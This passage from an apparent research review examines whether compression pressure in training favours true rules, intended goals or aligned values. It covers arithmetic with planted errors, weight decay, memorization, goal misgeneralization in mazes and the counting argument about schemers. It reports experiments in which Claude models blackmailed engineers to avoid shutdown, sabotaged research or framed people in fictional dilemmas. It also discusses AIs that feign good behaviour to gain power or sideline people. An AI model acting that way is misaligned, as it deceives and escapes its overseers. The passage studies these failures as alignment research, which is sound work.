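The low figures for small models partly reflect weak arithmetic. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without a false rule, the smallest still assigned 36% of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen, compared with 0.3% for the largest.

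No model favored correct solutions over consistently wrong ones. The models favored the correct solution in slightly under 50% of comparisons because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Real text gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models favored the true paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons.

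Frequency mattered more than truth when the errors were consistent. In the smallest models, the false solution won 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions were false, and 90% when 80% were false.

The 59% figure has its own weakness, because it counts only errors that the generator could produce. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to other wrong strings. Its share would be 59%, even though it gives the correct solution no more than its true frequency. Random errors might well encourage a model to spread probability over strings outside the list. Absolute probabilities would show whether the model prefers the correct solution, and without them the evidence for a preference is fairly weak.

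### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by comparing the probability a model gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are correct and that each of the others contains one of 12 equally likely errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution then has 92% of the combined probability in every pair, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data.

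At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share is 9 points above chance when Krestnikov counts all the errors, but 27.6 points above chance when the comparison includes only the single error used. The correct solution beats that error 37.4 points more often than chance. The pairwise measures therefore overstate the effect by a factor of three or four, and in smaller models they show an effect where the full count shows none.

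Splitting the errors helps in practice because a model that outputs its most probable answer will often be right even if most of its probability is on wrong answers. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors.

### Two experiments that failed to show compression

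Krestnikov designed two experiments to test whether compression causes the preference. In one, each type of problem had several false rules, and each wrong solution in the corpus followed one of them at random. With two rules, a compressor needs an extra bit per wrong solution to encode which rule applies, so Krestnikov expected this to favor the correct solution. The correct solution did win 79% of comparisons instead of 47%. But its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was 38.7%. The apparent gain came from splitting the probability of false answers among more of them.

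Krestnikov made this experiment the central argument of the paper's first version. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that argument, along with the claims that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference exists at every model size.

The other experiment varied the length of a single false rule. The rule replaced the product $a \cdot b$ with

$$a \cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,],$$

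where $T$ is a table of $L$ fixed numbers. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so if models favor the shorter description, the correct solution should do better as $L$ grows. At 86 million parameters, its share against the one error used rose from 55.6% with one number in the table to 71.8% with 64. Against all the errors the table could produce, it went from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models hadn't fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several entries, and the pairwise measure counted this as a preference for the truth.

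When the table has only one number, the false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size. Compression could explain this, since the false rule is the true rule plus an extra step. If so, longer tables should have strengthened the effect, but they didn't. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

The flat results are evidence against the idea that a longer description makes a falsehood less probable. They are not evidence that the models fail to compress, because an ideal compressor would score 50% in all these conditions.

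### When the model can predict the error

Krestnikov then kept the list of possible errors the same and changed how the corpus chose among them. In one corpus the choice was random. In others, it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, or on the sum of two or three such digits. In the hardest version it depended on the sum of all the numbers, which no model learned to use. These are the correct solution's shares on new problems, for models of a newer design:

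| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

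The correct solution kept a small advantage only when the models couldn't predict which error would appear. This result fits the compression account better than those of the other two experiments, because a predictable choice of error takes no extra bits to encode.

The details don't support reading the 43.4% as a shift toward falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the wrong answer that the digit selects, the correct one got about 64% of the probability. The two figures imply that roughly 24% of the probability went to the selected wrong answer and 32% to wrong answers that the corpus would never have given for that problem. If the models had learned the arithmetic and matched frequencies, they would score 50% whether or not they had learned to use the digit. The low share may therefore mean that the models learned arithmetic less well from this corpus. The corpora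 also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with.

The size of the advantage against random errors also depends on the architecture. At just over 410 million parameters, it was 6.8 points with the newer design and 1.2 with the older one. The best-supported conclusion seems to be that training on these corpora does little or nothing to filter out errors that follow a learnable pattern.

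### Weight decay when the model sees text once

Weight decay can't have influenced Krestnikov's main results much. At the settings used, it would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by at most 1.5% over the 5,000-step run. In Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiments, the same shrinkage took about 15 steps.

Large language models are commonly trained with a weight decay of 0.1. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that this doesn't act as a penalty on complexity when a model makes about one pass through its data. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text with and without weight decay. Even without it, the model did almost as well on new text as on its training text, so there was hardly any overfitting for weight decay to prevent. Weight decay also slightly lowered the final training loss, which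 a penalty on complexity would be expected to raise.

Their explanation is that weight decay changes the effective learning rate,

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{\eta_t}{\|w_t\|},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\|w_t\|$ is the parameter norm. A step of a given size changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one, so keeping the weights small amounts to taking larger steps. To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues turned weight decay off and adjusted the learning rate to give the same $\eta_{\text{eff}}$ throughout. The loss then followed the same course as it had with weight decay.

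This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format standard for training language models, the run without weight decay broke down partway through. Weight decay's second use is therefore to keep low-precision training stable. Neither use has much to do with finding a short description of the data.

The later paper *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) agrees that weight decay isn't needed to prevent overfitting in a single pass, but found that it didn't help optimization either. Ordinary language models with a billion parameters, trained once on 96 billion tokens, learned faster without weight decay.

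Stronger weight decay simplifies the weights in some respects. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses. The matrices stayed close to full rank with a weight decay of 0.1, while a value of 1.0 roughly halved their rank. Higher weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

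Simpler weights didn't always compress text better. Han and colleagues trained one of their models with different weight decays. After a long run, the validation loss was 2.61 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.71 with 1.0, a difference of about 0.14 bits per token. But the version with the higher loss did better after further training on reasoning tasks. The pressures to minimize loss on text and to simplify the network can favor different models.

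### Weight decay when the data repeat

Weight decay matters much more when a model sees the same text many times, as in the grokking experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters on as many as 16 passes through their data. In the simplest version of their formula, overfitting adds

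$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

to the validation loss, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The constant $P$ measures how much damage repetition does. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, although it made the loss worse when there was only one pass.

The best weight decay therefore depends on how often the data repeat. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the best value to be 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter model trained for 16 passes over the data, and 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for 8 passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports values up to 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size also affects how much a model can learn from repeated text.

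These results contradict D'Angelo and colleagues' broader claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer, unless its effect on repeated data also works through the learning rate. They also suggest that weight penalties will matter more for language models if developers run short of good text and have to repeat it. But all these studies measure mainly how well models predict text similar to their training data. A model that memorizes less and predicts such text better could still rely on heuristics or repeat common falsehoods.

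### How much a language model can store

Limited storage can also force a model to compress. To measure this limit, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and no rule can shorten it, so any reduction in its code length must come from memorization. The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total amount memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

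Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. With ordinary training, the extra digits therefore seem to store very little, although Lan and colleagues worry that a small weight with many digits could hide a lot of information.

Other estimates are lower. Song and Ye measured 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy found 0.5 to 1 bit with random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Repetition explains part of the spread. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a finding of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts factual storage at 2 to 4 bits,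 a range that looks too narrow given the newer results.

Even the highest estimate of a model's storage capacity is tiny compared with a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it has to reuse what it learns from one text to predict others. This pressure exists with or without weight decay.

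Morris and colleagues saw the change when they trained on real text. They measured how much of a text a model had memorized by how much better it compressed the text than a reference model trained on much more data. Memorization rose with dataset size until the model reached capacity, then fell. Performance on new text began to improve at about the same point. The result resembles the crossover between a lookup table and a rule, with the model's capacity setting the dataset size at which it happens.

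But a model whose storage is full only has to reuse information across texts, and it can do that with heuristics as well as exact rules. Storage for 29 billion bits would hold nearly a billion heuristics of 30 bits each. The model can also save bits by storing a false belief that many people repeat once and using it to predict many texts.

Larger models store more, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they also memorize faster, and that practice speeds up memorization. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training, the models learned the new set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after a single exposure. A single pass through the data therefore doesn't rule out memorization, and it may be easier for a larger model to memorize a fact that doesn't fit a general pattern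 than to revise the pattern.

### Reports of grokking in pretraining

Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills, but the change they describe comes from increasing the size of the dataset. There is less evidence that language models grok during training, as small networks do.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw most of its data about once. They counted a training text as memorized when its loss became low and stayed low. They briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance on test questions related to a group of training texts improved only after the loss on that group had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn.

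OLMoE sends each token through some of its subnetworks, called experts. After the training loss leveled off, the sequences of experts used for different texts became more similar. Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from memorizing individual texts to sharing knowledge between them, which would be a kind of compression that the training loss doesn't show.

The case for grokking here is weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on it, when the model can't yet have memorized it. They also grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, which partly accounts for the sudden improvement within each group.

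Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the delay. They avoid this problem by testing grammar directly. They gave models of 35 to 130 million parameters pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. They then separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not.

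On five types of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones. The code length of the unfamiliar phrases fell mostly during this interval. When the researchers divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they didn't see comparable delays.

A simpler explanation is that phrases found in the training text tend to contain more common words, which models learn sooner. Random groups can't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words. Muckatira and colleagues also arrived at the five contrasts by filtering 67 datasets, partly to find cases where a delay would be measurable. The delays are also short compared with the one in Power and colleagues' best-known run, where test accuracy took more than 100 times as many steps to begin climbing as training accuracy did. These models learned the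 unfamiliar phrases within the same 2,000 steps, while their overall training loss was still falling.

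## Whether the argument carries over from rules to goals

Training usually corrects an agent's mistakes of skill far more often than its mistakes about the goal. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun met obstacles throughout training and lost the reward when it ran into them. It never lost reward by ignoring the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level, where the agent was heading anyway. Compression pressure could therefore lead the same network to learn a nearly exact rule for dodging obstacles and a simple proxy for the goal.

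### Why skill can survive when the goal doesn't

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a stand-in such as "go to the end" a proxy goal and divides levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every behavior optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one behavior optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward by more than some fixed amount. If every training level is non-distinguishing, the reward gives an agent no incentive to abandon the proxy, however long training lasts.

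Description lengths also illustrate the difference between skills and goals. Suppose describing how an agent moves around takes 5,000 bits, plus 60 bits for the goal "get the coin" or 20 for "run to the end". Cutting 1,000 bits from its movement skills would make it hit obstacles in many levels, so an ideal compressor would keep those bits. Replacing "get the coin" with "run to the end" would save 40 bits without hurting its performance in training.

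Training also gives an agent more varied practice at skills than at pursuing the right goal. Dodging obstacles helps with almost any goal, so training on many tasks keeps improving it. An agent that plans can also correct its skills after deployment, because it can see that a jump fell short, but it gets no comparable signal when it jumps toward the wrong thing.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the structures behind a model's alignment may be more fragile than those behind its capabilities, although they say researchers understand little about how different structures respond to changes in the data.

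### Why a proxy might be cheaper

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that training favors proxies. The argument concerns a network that chooses its actions by searching for ones that score well on an internal objective. Training affects this objective only through the behavior it produces, so several objectives may do equally well. If training also favors brevity or speed, it will tend to select whichever of these objectives is shortest to describe or quickest to compute.

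The paper's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, yet people avoid pain and seek food without working out how each act affects their number of descendants. The brain receives pain directly as a signal. To pursue genetic fitness instead, it would need a concept of heredity just to represent the goal, and then a lot of calculation to decide whether a stubbed toe matters. A proxy goal such as avoiding pain has a shorter description and takes less computing time.

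The argument assumes that the network has a goal separate from its skills, which may not be true. An agent could be closer to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, with a tendency to move right built into the way it jumps. The agent would then have no separate goal for compression to shorten. A weaker version of the argument would still apply, because a complete policy that ignores the coin could be shorter than one that looks for it.

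The argument also assumes that the proxy is shorter for the network. In CoinRun this is plausible, since an agent can run to the end without recognizing a coin. It is less clear in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, so they had learned to follow color instead of shape. "Yellow thing" and "line-shaped thing" are about equally short in English. Color was presumably easier for the network to detect, but the main evidence for this is that the agents chose it, so using color's simplicity to predict that choice would be circular.

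None of the experiments on goals and values in this section measured complexity. They show which goal a network learned or how it behaved, so the claim that it learned the simpler option is an interpretation. A better test would adapt the method Marty and colleagues used on colored digits. It would train the same network in levels where only one of the goals earns a reward, measure how fast it learns each goal, and use those speeds to predict which goal it will learn when both earn the reward.

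### How rare the telling examples can be

The CoinRun agent never saw a distinguishing level, so it could not learn the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what happens when such levels are present but rare. They trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training drew levels from a fixed mix and optimized for average reward.

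| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Run to the end | 2% (Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero) |
| Cheese in the corner | Find the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Find the cheese | Find the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

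Below these shares, the agents in the three mazes still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored highly by the proxy and poorly by the intended goal, so their skills had carried over without the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that this can happen whenever training stops a little short of the best possible average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that agent. They deliberately left out the network's inductive bias, so the theorem shows only that this failure is possible, not that training will produce an agent that pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal.

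A preference for short descriptions could supply the missing step. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 more bits to describe than the proxy, but the proxy needs 5 extra bits for each level that distinguishes the two. The descriptions are then equally long after eight distinguishing levels, which takes 80 training levels if one in ten is distinguishing and 800,000 if one in 100,000 is. Ten times as much training should therefore make up for distinguishing levels that are ten times rarer. But when the researchers trained agents for substantially longer in the dish maze, standard training became only slightly more robust.

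A further difficulty in reinforcement learning might explain this. An agent that has learned to go straight to the dish rarely comes across cheese anywhere else, so even a level that separates the two may teach it little. If so, what the agent learns first affects what it can learn later, as the dynamical view holds.

The corner maze needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as the dish maze. This fits the simplicity argument, since the corner is always in the same place, while an agent has to look for a dish just as it has to look for cheese. But with two mazes and no measure of complexity, the evidence is only suggestive.

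The researchers then changed how training chose its levels. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. Instead of maximizing average reward, training can aim to minimize worst-case regret, using an adversary that searches for the levels where regret is highest. An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret exactly in the levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

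Their practical methods only approximate this ideal. One replays levels in which the agent has done badly, and another also makes small random edits to them. When 1% of levels in the corner maze were distinguishing, standard training learned the proxy, while every regret-based method learned the intended goal. The most capable method edited levels and was given the true best score for each one. It learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. When training started with no distinguishing levels, it could still succeed, but only if the edits could create some.

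The methods did worse when they had to estimate regret from the agent's own best past score. In the chest maze, distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score there by chance. Its best past score was therefore low, which made its estimated regret low too, and the adversary passed over these levels. The level-editing method then performed worse than standard training.

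These results are good evidence that the right data can overcome a network's bias toward a proxy. The intended goal was just as complex as before, but the proxy now led to more mistakes. The approach requires developers to create situations where the goal and the proxy call for different behavior, and to reward the right behavior in them, which is easy to do for a mouse in a maze.

### Whether aligned behavior is the complicated solution

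Moving a piece of cheese is much simpler than listing the ways a language model could misunderstand what people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this makes alignment especially vulnerable to simplicity bias. They imagine a developer who supplies a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together pick out one coherent way of behaving. That behavior may depend on many special cases and fine moral distinctions, even if it fits the training data best. A heuristic that almost always complies with the specifications could be much simpler.

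The argument applies even when the data are perfect. Suppose the heuristic and the aligned solution differ in only one conversation in 10,000, and the heuristic's loss is 5 nats higher in each of those. If the aligned solution's local learning coefficient were 50 higher, the heuristic would remain preferable under the free-energy formula until the training set reached about 1.4 million conversations.

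But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give no measurement of that difference for any pair of aligned and misaligned solutions. The experiment they cite, by Carroll and colleagues, is on regression, so it doesn't indicate whether an aligned model would resemble the simpler solution, which worked on new tasks, or the more complex one, which didn't. They also suggest that pruning a model or storing its weights at lower precision, which developers do to make it cheaper to run, could make the problem worse by sacrificing accuracy for simplicity. That seems plausible and would be easy to test.

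The main objection is that by the time alignment training begins, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want and value. It may therefore only need to learn which of its existing concepts should guide its behavior, rather than a list of special cases. If a model had a billion concepts, a code that treated them all equally would need 30 bits to single one out. Human values might therefore take few bits to specify this way, even if writing them out in full took millions.

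This reply also weakens the analogy with evolution. A brain couldn't easily aim at genetic fitness because it had no concept of it, whereas a language model has a detailed concept of what its users want. The CoinRun agent learned from pixels and rewards alone, so its tendency to run to the end is weak evidence about a model that already has concepts of coins and why a player might want one.

Unfortunately, pretraining also makes proxies easy to learn. A language model has concepts of both what the user would want on reflection and what the person rating the answer will approve of, and the two usually lead to the same answer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to other patterns that a model could pick up from real data. Some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any purpose and so recur throughout the record of human behavior. An AI might also learn that human decisions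 are worse than its own, and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them.

A concept can also be an approximation. A model learns its concept of what people want from text about familiar situations, so the concept may be wrong about unfamiliar ones even if training has pointed to exactly the right concept. When a goal is specified compactly by pointing to the model's concept of human values, how well the goal matches those values depends partly on how accurate the concept is.

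There is direct evidence that earlier training changes what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents about how the model is meant to behave, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Compression could easily explain this, since the documents presumably let the model encode one interpretation of the examples in fewer bits than another. But the difference could just as well come from what the model had learned to predict about its own behavior, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

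As with rules, how simple a goal is depends on the model and what it has already learned, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate this. Until someone does, how complex human values are to describe in English is only weak evidence of whether training will find them.

### Counting schemers

The problem is harder when models understand their training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of a schemer, a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making money or covering the Moon in solar panels, and still have the same reason to behave well for now.

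This leads to a counting argument. Far more goals would motivate scheming than would motivate good behavior for its own sake, so a schemer seems a serious possibility unless training favors the second group. Carlsmith considers the argument hazy but gives it real weight. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that training a goal-directed, sufficiently capable AI with ordinary methods would produce a schemer.

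A simplicity version of the argument holds that, with so many possible goals, at least one is likely to be simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith expects any such saving to be small in a sophisticated model. He also notes that a schemer has to work out that it should behave well, while a model that simply wants to behave well can skip that step. Scheming might therefore save a few bits of description but require extra computation, and it's unclear which matters more in training.

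Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Mingard and colleagues' small networks illustrate this point. The networks did much better than guessing on simple targets, even though almost none of the functions that fit their training data do. Counting the solutions that fit the data is thus a poor guide to which one a network will learn. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

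The objection to simply counting goals is right, but the argument can be repaired by counting the weight settings that produce each goal, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that simple functions take up far more settings than complex ones. The argument then depends almost entirely on description lengths. Suppose that each extra bit halves a solution's share of the weight settings, and that there are 1,000 possible schemers. Together, the schemers have about 31 times the intended solution's share if each takes 5 more bits to describe, but about 3% of its share if each takes 15 more.

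No existing method comes close to measuring these lengths to within ten bits in a large network. The repaired argument is valid, but it supports neither 25% nor 0.1%, so most of the difference between those estimates must come from other beliefs about how training works.

Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills separately from everything else. If goals are only a convenient summary of many learned behaviors, it makes little sense to ask which goal takes the fewest bits to encode. This objection has some force for today's models, whose behavior often varies with context. It would have less force for a system that reliably pursued one aim across very different situations, which is the kind of system Carlsmith is mainly concerned with.

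More training data may not help much here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could fix their agents' goals by finding levels in which the agents went wrong, but a successful schemer doesn't go wrong in training. It would reveal itself only where it had a real chance to gain power. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these cases dangerous inputs. He proposes first making sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs. The difficulty is getting this good behavior to extend to inputs that developers can't safely test.

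Well-behaved current models are therefore only partly reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on learned objectives, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. He says it would be a close choice between the considered values of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about future systems.

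### Principles or narrow habits

Developers can at least test whether alignment training changes a model's behavior in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic with a set of fictional dilemmas. In each, an AI with a strong goal has an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity in 22% of cases on average. The researchers gave it several kinds of further training:

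| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

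The second row is the most surprising because about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, in situations much like the test, made little difference. "Refuse to misbehave" would be a very short rule, and it fits every example, but the model didn't learn it reliably. Either the rule is not simple for this model, or the model learned some other way to predict the text.

The examples worked much better when the AI in them explained itself. Compression pressure may be one reason. If an example contains only a refusal, a model has little else to predict, and a narrow habit can be enough to predict it. Explanations of many different refusals have a lot in common, and a model that represents the underlying principle could predict them all more efficiently. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this idea. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations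 alone, and that using both seems to work best.

The last two rows of the table come closest to the distinction between a rule and a shortcut. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated misbehavior on the dilemmas, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits, even though its training examples looked much less like the test and contained less than a twentieth as much text.

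Production models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on synthetic dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The advice format wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation and rewrote the response to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The training seems to have carried over to new situations because of the quality of the reasoning, not because the examples differed from the test.

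Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories were about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers' explanation for the original misbehavior bears on which goals need little new information to encode. They think that Claude's earlier safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat, didn't cover situations where it acts on its own. When given a dramatic story about an AI, the model acted the way it had learned in pretraining that AIs in such stories behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.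 On this account, the model already had concepts of both the badly behaved AI of science fiction and the well-behaved assistant, but training had connected the assistant concept only to chat conversations.

Even after the new training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn an accurate description of a set of values without fully adopting them.

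Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they used mainly small and medium-sized models, can't rule out harmful behavior in situations that neither the dilemmas nor the audits cover, and don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Their improvements came from trying many versions of the training data, so the successful versions don't show how alignment training usually turns out.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but the agents could measure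 each problem and try again, and these results cover only the best methods they found.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team now puts more of its effort into tracing unwanted behavior to its causes, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of its thinking. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

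Lindsey's assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. Alignment training may usually produce narrow habits, with broader changes possible when developers choose the data carefully and check the effects on very different tests. Roughly this pattern would appear if narrow habits were easier for the model to learn, but it would also appear if the training examples didn't affect the parts of the network that control behavior in other situations.

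## How well failures outside the training data can be predicted

Researchers usually explain a network's failures after seeing them. Forecasting a failure before training the network is a harder test for any theory in this debate. Researchers can use compression to forecast failures correctly in small cases where they already know every plausible solution. For language models, the best forecasts so far come from methods that compare the training data with the situation of interest or extrapolate from already trained models, without measuring complexity.

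### What a compression forecast needs

To predict which solution a compressor will choose, we need to know the candidate solutions, how many bits this particular learner needs to encode each one, and how well each one fits the data. Predicting a failure also requires some knowledge of the inputs the system will receive later. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that MDL assumes the training data represent those inputs, which leaves distribution shift as a separate problem.

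Marty and colleagues trained a network on colored digits. Green meant "below 5" in three quarters of the training images, and red meant it in the rest. The network can classify the digits by shape or by color, which is the shortcut.

Suppose their prequential method, with the other features shuffled, gives a cost of 50 bits for color and 1,700 for shape. On held-out images, color leaves 0.81 bits per label unexplained. Shape leaves 0.05, because some of the handwriting is ambiguous. The crossover is at

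$$N^* = \frac{1{,}700 - 50}{0.81 - 0.05} \approx 2{,}170 \text{ images.}$$

The forecast is that a network trained on 1,000 images will classify by color and one trained on 10,000 will classify by shape. If the colors have the reverse meaning in half of all later images, the color network's accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%, and if they have it in every image, to zero. The shape network's accuracy would stay at about 99% in both cases. The bit counts don't have to be precise. If shape took 3,400 bits, the crossover would move to about 4,400 images and both predictions would still hold. Forecasts of this kind can work, since the switches Marty and colleagues predicted closely matched the ones they observed.

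Nobody can write down such a list of candidates for a large language model, and a single omission can reverse the forecast. If Marty and colleagues had left the watermarks off their list, for example, the calculation would have implied that more data always makes the network more reliable.

The complexity of each candidate rule is also hard to measure. Shuffling colors is easy, but nobody knows how to shuffle what a user would want on reflection without changing what the person rating the answer will approve of. Each candidate also needs its own series of training runs, which would take far too much compute for pretraining. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, takes little enough compute to repeat. Measuring complexity this way would also account for what the model already knows, but none of the forecasting studies described below did this.

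Fit is easier to measure, unless the candidates disagree only on rare examples, which one would then have to find.

Even without a full list of candidates, a difference in length can imply a failure on particular inputs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to work through nested calculations such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with answers modulo 10. One model reads the entire written trace of the calculation at every step. The other, a recursive model, works on each subproblem in a separate context containing only that subproblem, and passes back only the answer.

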